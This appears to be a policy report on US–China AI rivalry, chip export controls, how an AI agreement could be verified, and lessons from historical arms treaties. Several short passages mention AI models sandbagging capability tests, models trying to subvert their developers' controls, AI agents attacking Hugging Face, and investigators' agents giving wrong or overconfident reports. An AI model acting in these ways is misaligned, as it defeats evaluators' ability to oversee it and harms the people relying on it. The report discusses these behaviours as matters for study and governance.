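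Restrictions also give the United States something to bargain with. A Townhall opinion piece (2026) claims that the first US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing "because there was no leverage", and that there is leverage now. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) say the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. Such a threat can encourage a deal only if Washington would drop it once China agreed. The Geneva talks fit this argument poorly, because the United States had restricted chip exports since 2022 and tightened the limits seven months before the talks, so it already had some leverage if controls were enough to create it.

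Finally, a concentrated chip supply could make an agreement easier to enforce. Only a few companies make the best chips and the machines that print them, so the governments that license their sales can limit a country's compute and punish a breach by cutting off supply. Keeping compute scarce also reduces the number of developers that have to agree. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one lab was determined to race would fall from 67% with five labs to 36% with two.

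Smuggling weakens this advantage. Licensed sales leave a record of where chips go, but smugglers conceal it, so the restrictions have hidden part of China's compute from the inspectors that an agreement would need.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, gave the classic account of the *security dilemma*. The steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure, and the other's response can leave the first no safer than before. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attack had the advantage over defence and when states could not tell defensive measures from offensive ones.

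AI may meet both conditions. Smith points out on Noahpinion that AI hacking has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction, since a country with much better models could attack its rival's networks and use the same models to defend its own. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore disagree about which of them is ahead, and each can fear that it is behind.

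Controls are open to the same suspicion. When the United States restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, it said it wanted to keep sensitive technology from restricted countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry said the rule departed from a consensus between the two presidents. The ministry threatened countermeasures but also called for consultation. These are public statements by a government that wants looser controls, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe.

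However, American texts give those leaders some reason to be suspicious. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo quotes a 2024 essay in which Amodei hoped that a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The coalition would isolate its worst adversaries until it was in their interest to "give up competing with democracies" in return for the benefits of AI. A Chinese official who had read the essay could easily see Amodei's 2026 proposal for joint safety work as the next stage of the same plan. China's commerce ministry attacked that proposal within weeks.

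In AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, Miles Brundage and Grace Werner recommend reassuring Chinese leaders that the United States does not mean to use AI to destabilise their rule. If the leaders believed this, they would have more room to take precautions. Such reassurance is difficult to combine with seeking the largest possible lead, because the lead itself frightens them.

The US and China have begun to copy each other's restrictions. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how American officials came to use export controls to decide who may have the most capable models, partly because they feared that Chinese users would use those models to attack American infrastructure. China had the same fear about the US and was moving towards requiring its best models to be closed and available only to approved users. Chinese authorities also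 told people to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing the danger of American surveillance. Such measures shrink a trade that gives both countries a reason to avoid a breakdown. Chinese open models, for example, account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

Triolo's most direct objection to the controls is that they have blocked an international safety regime, because no rules can be globally acceptable without China. American blacklists, for example, make it harder for leading Chinese AI organisations to attend international conferences. He weakens his case by claiming that China's leading developers have little or no connection to its military. But Anthropic says the Chinese military already buys commercial systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Still, even a justified restriction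 can prevent contact between the people who would have to design an agreement.

The most dangerous response to being left behind would be an attack. Triolo fears that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, where a single company makes most of the advanced chips those companies use. China would also lose less from a halt in production if it could not buy those chips. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that an attack would happen, since officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and neither government would lightly attack a nuclear power. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American measures meant to win a race could help start one.

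### Would China accept second place?

Anthropic and Smith expect a rival to be more cooperative when it is clearly behind. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that a close race gives both sides the best reason to stop. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who leads by nine and a half miles should run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

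Suppose that two sides are racing, and that winning is worth 1, losing is worth −3 and cancelling the race is worth 0. A side then expects to gain from racing only if its chance of winning is above 75%. At even odds, both expect −1 and would rather cancel. If one side has a 90% chance, it expects 0.6 and wants to race, while the other expects −2.6 and wants to stop. A large lead can therefore prevent a truce, which both sides must agree to, because it makes the leader less willing even as it makes the other side more willing.

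In the model by Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, the leader was more willing to slow down. The two arguments are about different agreements. Cancelling a race takes away the leader's advantage, but pacing keeps the competitors in the same order, so the leader gives up little and the laggard loses its chance to overtake. Amodei wants pacing that preserves the American lead. Salib predicts that China will not agree to pacing that keeps it permanently in second place.

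In 2025 Goldstein and Salib proposed a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, in which the two governments would have equal control. Chip restrictions aim to keep a rival behind, but this laboratory was meant to give both countries the most powerful systems at the same time, so that neither came second. Each would still worry that the other was racing in secret, so the laboratory would have to remain the best in the world. That would be hard while private labs in both countries were competing to beat it.

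Goldstein and Salib also consider the objection that an AI race has *momentum*, meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the last. This would be true if better AI sped up work on its successors, and a country with a lead would then gain the most by pressing on. They reply that extra effort gains the least when two countries are nearly tied, because each can match the other. If they are right, controls that turn a near tie into a large lead for one country also weaken that country's reason to stop.

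### An example with unequal sides

Two sides that have already signed an agreement face the same problem when they decide whether to keep it. In the earlier repeated game, with T at 10, R at 6, P at 4 and a detection lag of one period, each side would keep the agreement only if δ, the weight it gives to the next period, was at least (T − R)/(T − P), or 0.67.

Suppose one side restricts the other's access to chips. The restricting side gains more by racing alone against a weakened rival, so its T rises to 11. It does better when both sides race, so its P rises to 5. The restricted side's T falls to 7 and its P to 3, while its R depends on whether the agreement eases the controls.

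| Side | T | R | P | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either side, no controls | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Restricting side | 11 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Restricted side, controls stay | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Restricted side, controls eased | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0.25 |

If δ is 0.8 for both sides, both would keep an agreement without controls. With controls, the restricted side would keep it under either set of terms, but the restricting side would break it. The controls shift the temptation to defect to the side that imposed them, so in this example China would have more need to inspect American data centres than the United States would have to inspect Chinese ones.

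The result depends on what the restricting side gets from the agreement. If keeping its controls were worth one extra point, its R would be 7 and it would need a δ of only 0.67. Both sides would then comply at a δ of 0.8, which is the best case for Amodei's policy. But the restricted side would be only one point better off than in an open race, so a modest improvement in its own chipmaking could make it leave.

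Easing the controls leaves more room for a bargain. At a δ of 0.8, the restricting side needs an R of at least 6.2 to comply, while the restricted side needs only 3.8. The restricted side could therefore give up as much as 2.2 of the 6 points it gets from cooperating, perhaps by accepting stricter inspections or guaranteeing supplies of rare earths. A concession worth 0.2 points to the restricting side would be enough to make both comply.

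Extra chips would also make cheating more rewarding. If they raised the restricted side's T to 10, it would need a δ of 0.57, which is still lower than in the game without controls because the other side could reimpose controls after a breach. If the restricted side had stockpiled enough chips for new controls to hardly matter, its P would rise to 4 and the required δ would return to 0.67. Rented computing power would therefore be a safer concession than exported chips, because a foreign data centre can cut off a customer after a breach, while chips already in China can't be recalled. The November rule restricted rented computing power, the form of access that would be easiest to offer and withdraw.

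Controls affect an agreement differently if the race is a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma", as Katzke and Futerman argue. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But they point out that a rival might attack to prevent this, that the winner could lose control of the system, and that whoever controlled it could overturn democracy at home. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state and no other outcome is worth more than 2. Their printed table seems to have two entries swapped, because it makes restraint the better choice even against a rival that races. With those entries corrected, racing is worth 2 if the rival holds back and 1 if it races, while holding back against a rival that races is worth 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is at least about an 11% chance that its rival will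 too.

Adding a point to both T and P, as controls did for the restricting side above, raises that figure only to 22%. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers, controls matter mainly by changing what each side believes about the other. They also think the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Chip controls could then coexist with an agreement, but Beijing would have to see the difference between the two aims, and the same chips would serve both.

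### What relief from controls is worth

The United States has hardly tested the bargaining argument, because it has eased controls without asking for restraint on AI. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, he seemed to get nothing from Beijing in return, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Six weeks earlier, he won a trade truce from Xi without offering chips. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that the administration's deal-making contradicts any commitment to strict controls. The deal-making also uses up a concession that a negotiator on AI might have wanted to offer.

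Beijing's response raises doubts about how much it would give up for finished chips. It told Chinese firms to pause their H200 orders and steered them towards domestic chips, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a blogger's summary of reports by Nikkei and Reuters. Yet the same post says that China's clearest request before the September summit was for looser export controls. China had also sought access to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly.

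These reports are consistent if Beijing mainly wants the means to make its own chips. The Carnegie Endowment expects Beijing to keep customers on Huawei products and use foreign ones to fill the gaps. Supplying memory and chipmaking tools might then win more restraint from Beijing than supplying finished chips, but it would also end American leverage sooner.

The leverage will shrink anyway as China builds its own supply chain. Once China runs its AI on Huawei chips, threatening to cut off Nvidia chips will have little effect, and foreign governments will need Beijing's consent to put reporting devices on Chinese chips. This matters less if dangerous AI arrives in the next few years, because Huawei's output is still so small compared with Nvidia's that the United States will probably keep much of its leverage over that period. But if dangerous AI is a decade away, the controls may have encouraged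 a Chinese chip industry that no later agreement can limit from outside.

Triolo suggests easing controls on chips for running trained models to build confidence. This would be a smaller concession than selling the best training chips, but it would not be harmless. Triolo explains that these chips are necessary for reasoning models and AI agents, the systems both governments worry about.

China would also have to believe that any relief would last. Chen Hong of East China Normal University said the November rule was hasty and reflected "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Global Times is state media and chose to print his view, but the repeated reversals in American policy since 2022 support it. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that one department's promise would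 hold if opinion in Congress changed.

The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the rule came days before the two presidents were due to meet and officials were expected to hold their first AI dialogue. That timing could be seen as pressure, but the rule's stated aim was to protect American technology, so Beijing had no condition it could meet to have the rule lifted. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that when a reporter asked on 23 November whether China was negotiating to buy less advanced chips, the foreign ministry only repeated its objection to the controls.

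### Has anyone spent a lead on safety?

The argument that a lead gives a developer time for safety work assumes that the developer will use the time that way. Anthropic has done so to a limited extent, by delaying some releases and one training run. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. This is the company's own account, and the lead it gave up was mostly over other American labs. Export controls do not create that kind of lead.

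The United States as a whole has a weaker record. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no limit on the pace of frontier development. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump insisting that the country is ahead of China and will stay there. Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing. Democracies have time to set rules for AI in that scenario, but it does not show them slowing down.

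Supporters of controls can answer that the American lead has never been long enough for the United States to slow down. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Wire China that he backed the chip controls in January 2023 because they seemed likely to create a big American lead. He now argues that they have failed. If he is right, the past few years do not show what the United States would do with a big lead. But the people in Washington whom Qian asked could not say how large a lead would be enough, so they might not know when to slow down.

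### What evidence would settle the dispute?

If restrictions create leverage, China should offer more when the United States tightens them, but if they mainly deepen the security dilemma, it should retaliate or withdraw from talks. Past events fit neither prediction cleanly. The Geneva talks failed while controls were in force, and the September 2026 agreement on a hotline for AI incidents came after Washington had eased some of them. But AI agents had attacked Hugging Face in the months before that agreement, and the attack gave both governments a new reason to talk.

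A conditional offer would be a better test. The United States could license a fixed amount of rented computing power to China in return for inspections of China's largest training runs, and cancel the licences after a breach. If China accepted while the two countries' models were close in capability, that would be evidence against the view that it will agree only when the United States has a commanding lead. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because China might object to the inspections, distrust the promise or think it could do without the computing power. Repeating the offer with a different amount of computing power or lighter inspections would help show which of these reasons mattered.

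How the United States uses any extra lead would also be informative. By ChinaTalk's figures, the November rule might delay Chinese labs by two months, about as long as Amodei wants labs to wait before using new models in AI research. If Congress imposed that wait after the rule took effect, it would be the first time that export controls had helped offset the time lost to a slowdown. If American labs instead used the two months to get further ahead, China would have better evidence that American talk of safety is a bid for dominance.

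## Could each side check that the other complies?

A deal that traded computing power for inspections would work only if inspectors could tell a large training run from other uses of the same chips. Governments can already see many big data centres from outside, but they cannot yet check what the chips inside compute. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after a few years of serious work.

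### What each limit leaves to observe

| What the agreement limits | What others could observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for training | Chips, buildings, electricity use and computing records | The same equipment also serves customers |
| Automated AI research | Records of what AI systems do inside a lab | It looks much like ordinary software work |
| Release of new models | Whether the public can use them | A lab can keep using a model in private |
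| Particular capabilities | Results of tests on the model | Testers need access, and a model may underperform on purpose |

A ban on release is the easiest of these to check. A limit on automated research would do more to prevent a loss of control, but inspectors would need access to a lab's internal records to check it.

Compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model may fit in a few lines of code and requires no new building.

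Hidden software progress can also weaken a treaty even if nobody breaks it. Suppose the treaty caps training runs at 10^26 operations, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. After two years, a run at the cap would achieve what takes 9 × 10^26 operations today. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, which would require agreeing on how fast software was improving in labs they could not see into.

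### Watching from outside

States have long used satellites, radar and intercepted signals to watch each other's weapons without the other side's help. Arms-control treaties since 1972 have called these methods *national technical means*, and the parties to several treaties promised not to interfere with them.

Satellites can show a data centre under construction, its cooling equipment and its connection to the grid. Heat and electricity use can indicate whether it is running. States can already use these methods, but the methods cannot distinguish a training run from heavy customer use. A government can also evade detection by putting chips in an existing factory or dividing them among small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so they propose inspecting small sites as well as large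 ones.

Spies and hackers may learn much more than a satellite can. Harack and colleagues expect intelligence services to help catch false declarations, but doubt they could reliably track all the computing in a rival's data centres.

### Counting chips

A registry would track each advanced chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Inspectors could then visit the site, compare serial numbers with the registry and ask about any missing chips.

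Random checks work well when a cheat has to move a lot of chips. If a country had 2 million registered chips and secretly moved 290,000 of them, checking 20 chips at random would give inspectors about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If the country had 10 million, inspectors would need about 100 checks for similar confidence. This works only if the country can't move chips back before the inspectors arrive.

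A registry would be easiest to start with new chips, because few factories make them. Chips already in circulation are harder to register, and smuggled ones may never be recorded. Harack and colleagues also warn that the most powerful consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. If an agreement exempted them to save trouble, a cheat could buy them in bulk.

### Secure records of computing

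To check what registered chips have been doing, a verifier needs records that their owner cannot falsify. Harack and colleagues propose a system that would work in four steps:

1. While a computation runs, trusted hardware produces a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string that matches the exact code and data involved but does not reveal them.
2. The owner later sends the code and data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
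3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitment and test whether it complied with the agreement.
4. Only the result of the test leaves the building.

The trusted hardware could be the AI chip itself. Some leading chips already offer *confidential computing*, which lets parties run a program on private data and see only the results. Alternatively, new devices in the data centre's network could make commitments about all its traffic. A cheat could tamper with either kind of hardware or connect a hidden cable, so inspectors would have to examine the equipment first and then monitor it continuously.

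Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install separate network devices within several months. Engineers can make these devices with older manufacturing methods, which makes them easier for both sides to examine. Adding new features to AI chips would take several years, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, is more cautious about whether verification is ready. He identifies six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes, but says significant technical progress is needed before states could rely on the results. The estimate of several months is therefore best read as the time needed to install a first version. Finding out whether that version can withstand a hostile government would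 probably take longer.

### Chips that enforce the limit

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees go further than records. In the design that Aarne and Petrie discuss, each AI chip shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor can certify what the AI chip has done and block it from doing something the rules forbid. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device disables itself.

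Each side would have to trust that the other had not hidden a weakness in the design. Existing commercial security chips do little to support that trust, because manufacturers rush them to market and do not design them to resist governments. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could develop a new design together and justify every choice to each other. If they could not cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Using two processors might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

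Factories would need supervision too. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each bloc there and taking apart about one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. Secret large-scale training would require far more than 1,000, so the inspectors would almost certainly pick some of them. The inspections would offer almost no protection against model theft, which might require only one compromised device, and that device would have a 0.1% chance of being picked.

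Aarne and Petrie believe a basic version of the whole system could grow fairly quickly. It would not control ordinary chips that a state had stockpiled beforehand.

### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors can notice things that monitoring devices were not designed to detect, such as a team that has stopped coming to meetings. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work beside lab and data-centre staff, question them and use AI agents to search company records. The article compares an unapproved training run under such a regime to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison holds only for sites that the inspectors know about.

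AI agents may not be ready to search the records either. After the attack on Hugging Face, two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

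Interviews and whistleblower schemes are quick to set up because they need no new hardware. But a government can undermine them by coaching or threatening its staff, or by hiding the purpose of the work from most of them. Harack and colleagues would use these methods to support technical checks, but would not let an agreement depend on them alone.

### Hiding a training run

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 operations, and one party secretly wants a model that takes 10^27. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. One chip would complete about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so the run would need about 290,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 400 megawatts, about as much as 330,000 American homes.

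The party could make the project less conspicuous by running it for longer, dividing it or waiting for better software:

| Plan | Chips | Power | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 290,000 | 400 MW | 100 days |
| One site, slower | 97,000 | 135 MW | 300 days |
| Ten sites | 29,000 at each | 40 MW at each | 100 days |
| One site, after software becomes three times as efficient | 97,000 | 135 MW | 100 days |

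If the party built a new site and filled it with registered chips, every method could detect it. The times below are rough estimates for this example and assume that each method works as intended.

| Method | What it could notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and energy monitoring | A large new building and its power supply | During construction, perhaps a year before the run |
| Chip registry and inspections | Chips missing from their declared sites | At the next round of checks, perhaps one to three months after the move |
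| Secure records | A run above the cap on monitored chips | At the next report, perhaps within a month |
| Enforcing hardware | A forbidden job | Immediately, because the chips would not run it |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff who know about the project | Anywhere from a few days to never |
| Embedded evaluators | A run at the lab where they work | Within days or weeks |

A more careful government would use unregistered chips and spread them among ten existing industrial buildings. The registry would then show nothing missing, the chips would have no monitoring devices and no evaluator would work at the sites. All three methods would fail together because each depends on the government declaring its chips. The other side would have to rely on intelligence and insiders.

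Insiders might be enough to expose a secret training run. If 200 people knew about the run and each had an independent 1% chance of revealing it before it finished, the chance that at least one would reveal it is 87%. If harsh punishment for leaking cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the figure would fall to 18%. Any discovery after 100 days would come too late to stop the training, and the longer a breach goes unnoticed, the more there is to gain from cheating.

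Counting the existing chips before the treaty takes effect is therefore at least as important as monitoring them afterwards. For China, the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is by itself more than four times the number the hidden run would need. China would face a different problem in checking the United States, which has so many more chips that 290,000 would be a small share of its total.

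### What inspections give away

Checks thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets or military targets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. A state will sign only if it can see enough of its rival's activities to detect cheating without letting the rival see enough to threaten it. If detecting cheating requires more openness than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

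The trade-off is severe for AI because much of its value is easy to copy. An inspector with access to a lab's computers might be able to copy the model weights and leave with them, which is not possible with a missile. A complete list of data centres would also help a rival choose where to strike, which matters more if states adopt the policy of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

Secure records and the neutral data centre are meant to avoid this problem. The verifier would learn whether a run complied without seeing the code, and the owner would not see the verifier's secret tests, so could not prepare for them. But the neutral data centre would hold valuable secrets from both sides, making it an exceptional target for spies. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that it would need the best security available and that a realistic plan for building one is still needed.

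Encryption does less to protect the location of a data centre, because inspectors have to visit the hardware. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that a visit reveals nothing else. Another idea is to build data centres in containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to secret locations. Researchers do not yet know how to keep monitoring the containers after the move.

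States could also delay the checks until the information was less sensitive. This would protect secrets, but it would also delay detection. In the example of the hidden run, a three-month delay would use up nearly all of the 100 days.

The trade-off is hardest to ease for AI in weapons. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of work, states could verify compliance with rules on such systems only to a limited extent, because weapons move around and armies will not let a rival examine them closely. A treaty on frontier training could leave weapons out, but it would then need a way to ensure that exempt military chips were not used to train frontier models.

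### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs have gone further than states in letting outsiders inspect their work. In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making it possible to verify promises about the pace of development, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic announced its most extensive arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. The METR employees have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Withholding the architecture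 protects trade secrets, but it could make it harder for METR to judge how fast Anthropic's software is improving.

METR's access might allow it to check some of the promises Anthropic made in November. Someone with an employee's view of the company could see whether pre-training of the next model had waited until January, or whether a new model was helping with capability research in its first 14 days. Other evaluators could see less. Reuters describes three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

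OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

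This is much less than Altman promised in September. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of an evaluation team and choose which staff they speak to. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the evaluators have no access to Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A rival that wanted to know whether OpenAI had paused a training run would therefore learn little from the evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) does describe one useful protection: the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of its reports will at least know what it could not examine.

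OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own evaluators, and no law yet requires them to continue the evaluations. Evaluators can examine only a lab that gives them access. If the two companies agreed on a pace of development, each would need the other's evaluators to have enough access to detect a breach and enough freedom to report it.

Neither the United States nor China has evaluators inside the other's labs to check promises about pace. The two countries have no agreement on pace to check, and at the end of November Amodei was still only proposing coordination with China on safety. The arrangement used for labs would also be hard to copy between states. A company can sue an evaluator who leaks its secrets, but a government that admits foreign inspectors has to assume that some will report to an intelligence service. A government could also move a forbidden project to a military site closed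 to inspectors.

The lack of checks already gives politicians a reason not to slow down. Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause frontier development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses his answer to illustrate the "assurance dilemma", the difficulty of knowing whether an adversary will keep its word.

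Governments could start on the slowest parts of verification before they agree on any limits. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments track AI chips and the machines that make them, fund research on monitoring devices and let academics from different countries work on the problem together. Most of this requires no trust in a rival. If governments start only after signing a treaty, it will go largely unverified for months while engineers install the first devices, or for years if the treaty depends on new chips.

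## When have military rivals limited their weapons, and why did some limits fail?

Rival powers have often signed arms treaties without strong ways to verify compliance. In the six cases below, secret cheating did less damage than one might expect. Some treaties left rivals free to compete in other weapons, and three ended because a government openly withdrew. The worst known cheating, the Soviet biological weapons programme, violated a treaty that had no inspections.

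| Case | What it limited | Who led | How states checked | What the sides gained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | United States | Declared building plans, naval attachés | Savings for all, and no new American bases near Japan | Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All atomic weapons (proposed) | United States | An international agency (proposed) | Nothing | No agreement |
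| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests except underground | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Remote sensors | Less fallout, with testing still possible | Still in force |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences | United States, Soviet Union | Satellites | A more predictable rival | United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States, Soviet Union | Inspectors and satellites | Removal of missiles that could strike within minutes | Collapsed in 2019 |
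| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | Britain, United States | No inspections | Less risk that a cheap weapon would spread | In force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |

### Battleships and atomic bombs

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference in 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction. The treaty gave the United States, Britain and Japan battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Japan wanted a larger share, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would settle for less. The treaty had no inspectors, but each navy told the others when it started a large ship and how big it would be, and battleships took years to build.

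The limits on battleships largely held. But the treaty capped the size of cruisers and not their number, so the navies competed to build large cruisers until a second treaty closed most of this loophole in 1930. By then, Japanese officers who resented the ratio were gaining influence. Weeks after Japan ratified the second treaty, a nationalist shot the prime minister who had supported it. Japan gave two years' notice in 1934 and then left. Better inspections would not have prevented this, because Japan withdrew openly.

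The Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations for the United States in June 1946, never took effect. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace it to a report written for the State Department by a group of experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The experts thought inspection alone could not stop a state from building a bomb, so they wanted an international agency to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Baruch's version weakened the proposed agency and removed the Security Council veto on punishing violators.

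Baruch also wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end, which meant it could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process. The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order. States would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the Security Council veto would still apply. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both immediately.

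A similar dispute could arise over AI. If the United States asked China to declare all its smuggled chips before easing any export controls, China would have to disclose them first and trust the United States to ease the controls afterward. Both sides would risk less if they traded rented computing power for inspections in small steps.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better order would have saved the plan in 1946. Stalin was already committed to building his own bomb, many American officials wanted to keep theirs, and both governments were using the talks for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

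### Limits that stopped where detection stopped

The Partial Test Ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which sensors could detect from far away. Small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so banning them would have required inspectors. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year, the Soviets offered at most three, and they could not agree. Once they left underground tests out, they finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

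Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no clear, prominent case of a state breaking a test ban. The main possible exception is a suspected test in 1979, for which the evidence is mixed. But the treaty did little to slow the arms race, as both superpowers carried out more tests after signing it than before.

SALT I had a similar weakness. According to Baker, the Soviets refused inspections because they feared espionage, so the agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had already begun to deploy the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads. The Americans replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with it, adding 1,100 warheads without building another launcher. The Soviet Union soon deployed missiles that carried even more.

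The ABM Treaty, signed on the same day, limited defences against missiles. Each side feared that a good enough defence would let its rival strike first and survive the response. In 1983, American intelligence used satellites alone to find the best-known violation, a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. The United States later withdrew from the treaty because it wanted defences against smaller powers such as North Korea.

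The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* credits the SALT agreements with preparing the way for later cuts. This is plausible, since Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. But START I, which required large cuts in long-range weapons, came 19 years after SALT I. If AI keeps improving at anything like its recent rate, 19 years would be too long to wait for a stronger agreement to follow the first.

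### Inspectors, and a treaty without them

By 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was willing to let in American inspectors. Under the INF Treaty, each side declared where its missiles were. The other side's inspectors counted and measured them and kept a permanent watch outside a few missile factories. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, especially the remote methods. But the treaty still failed, because five years of accusations did not make Russia give up the missile. The United States also had less reason to stay in a treaty that put no limits on China.

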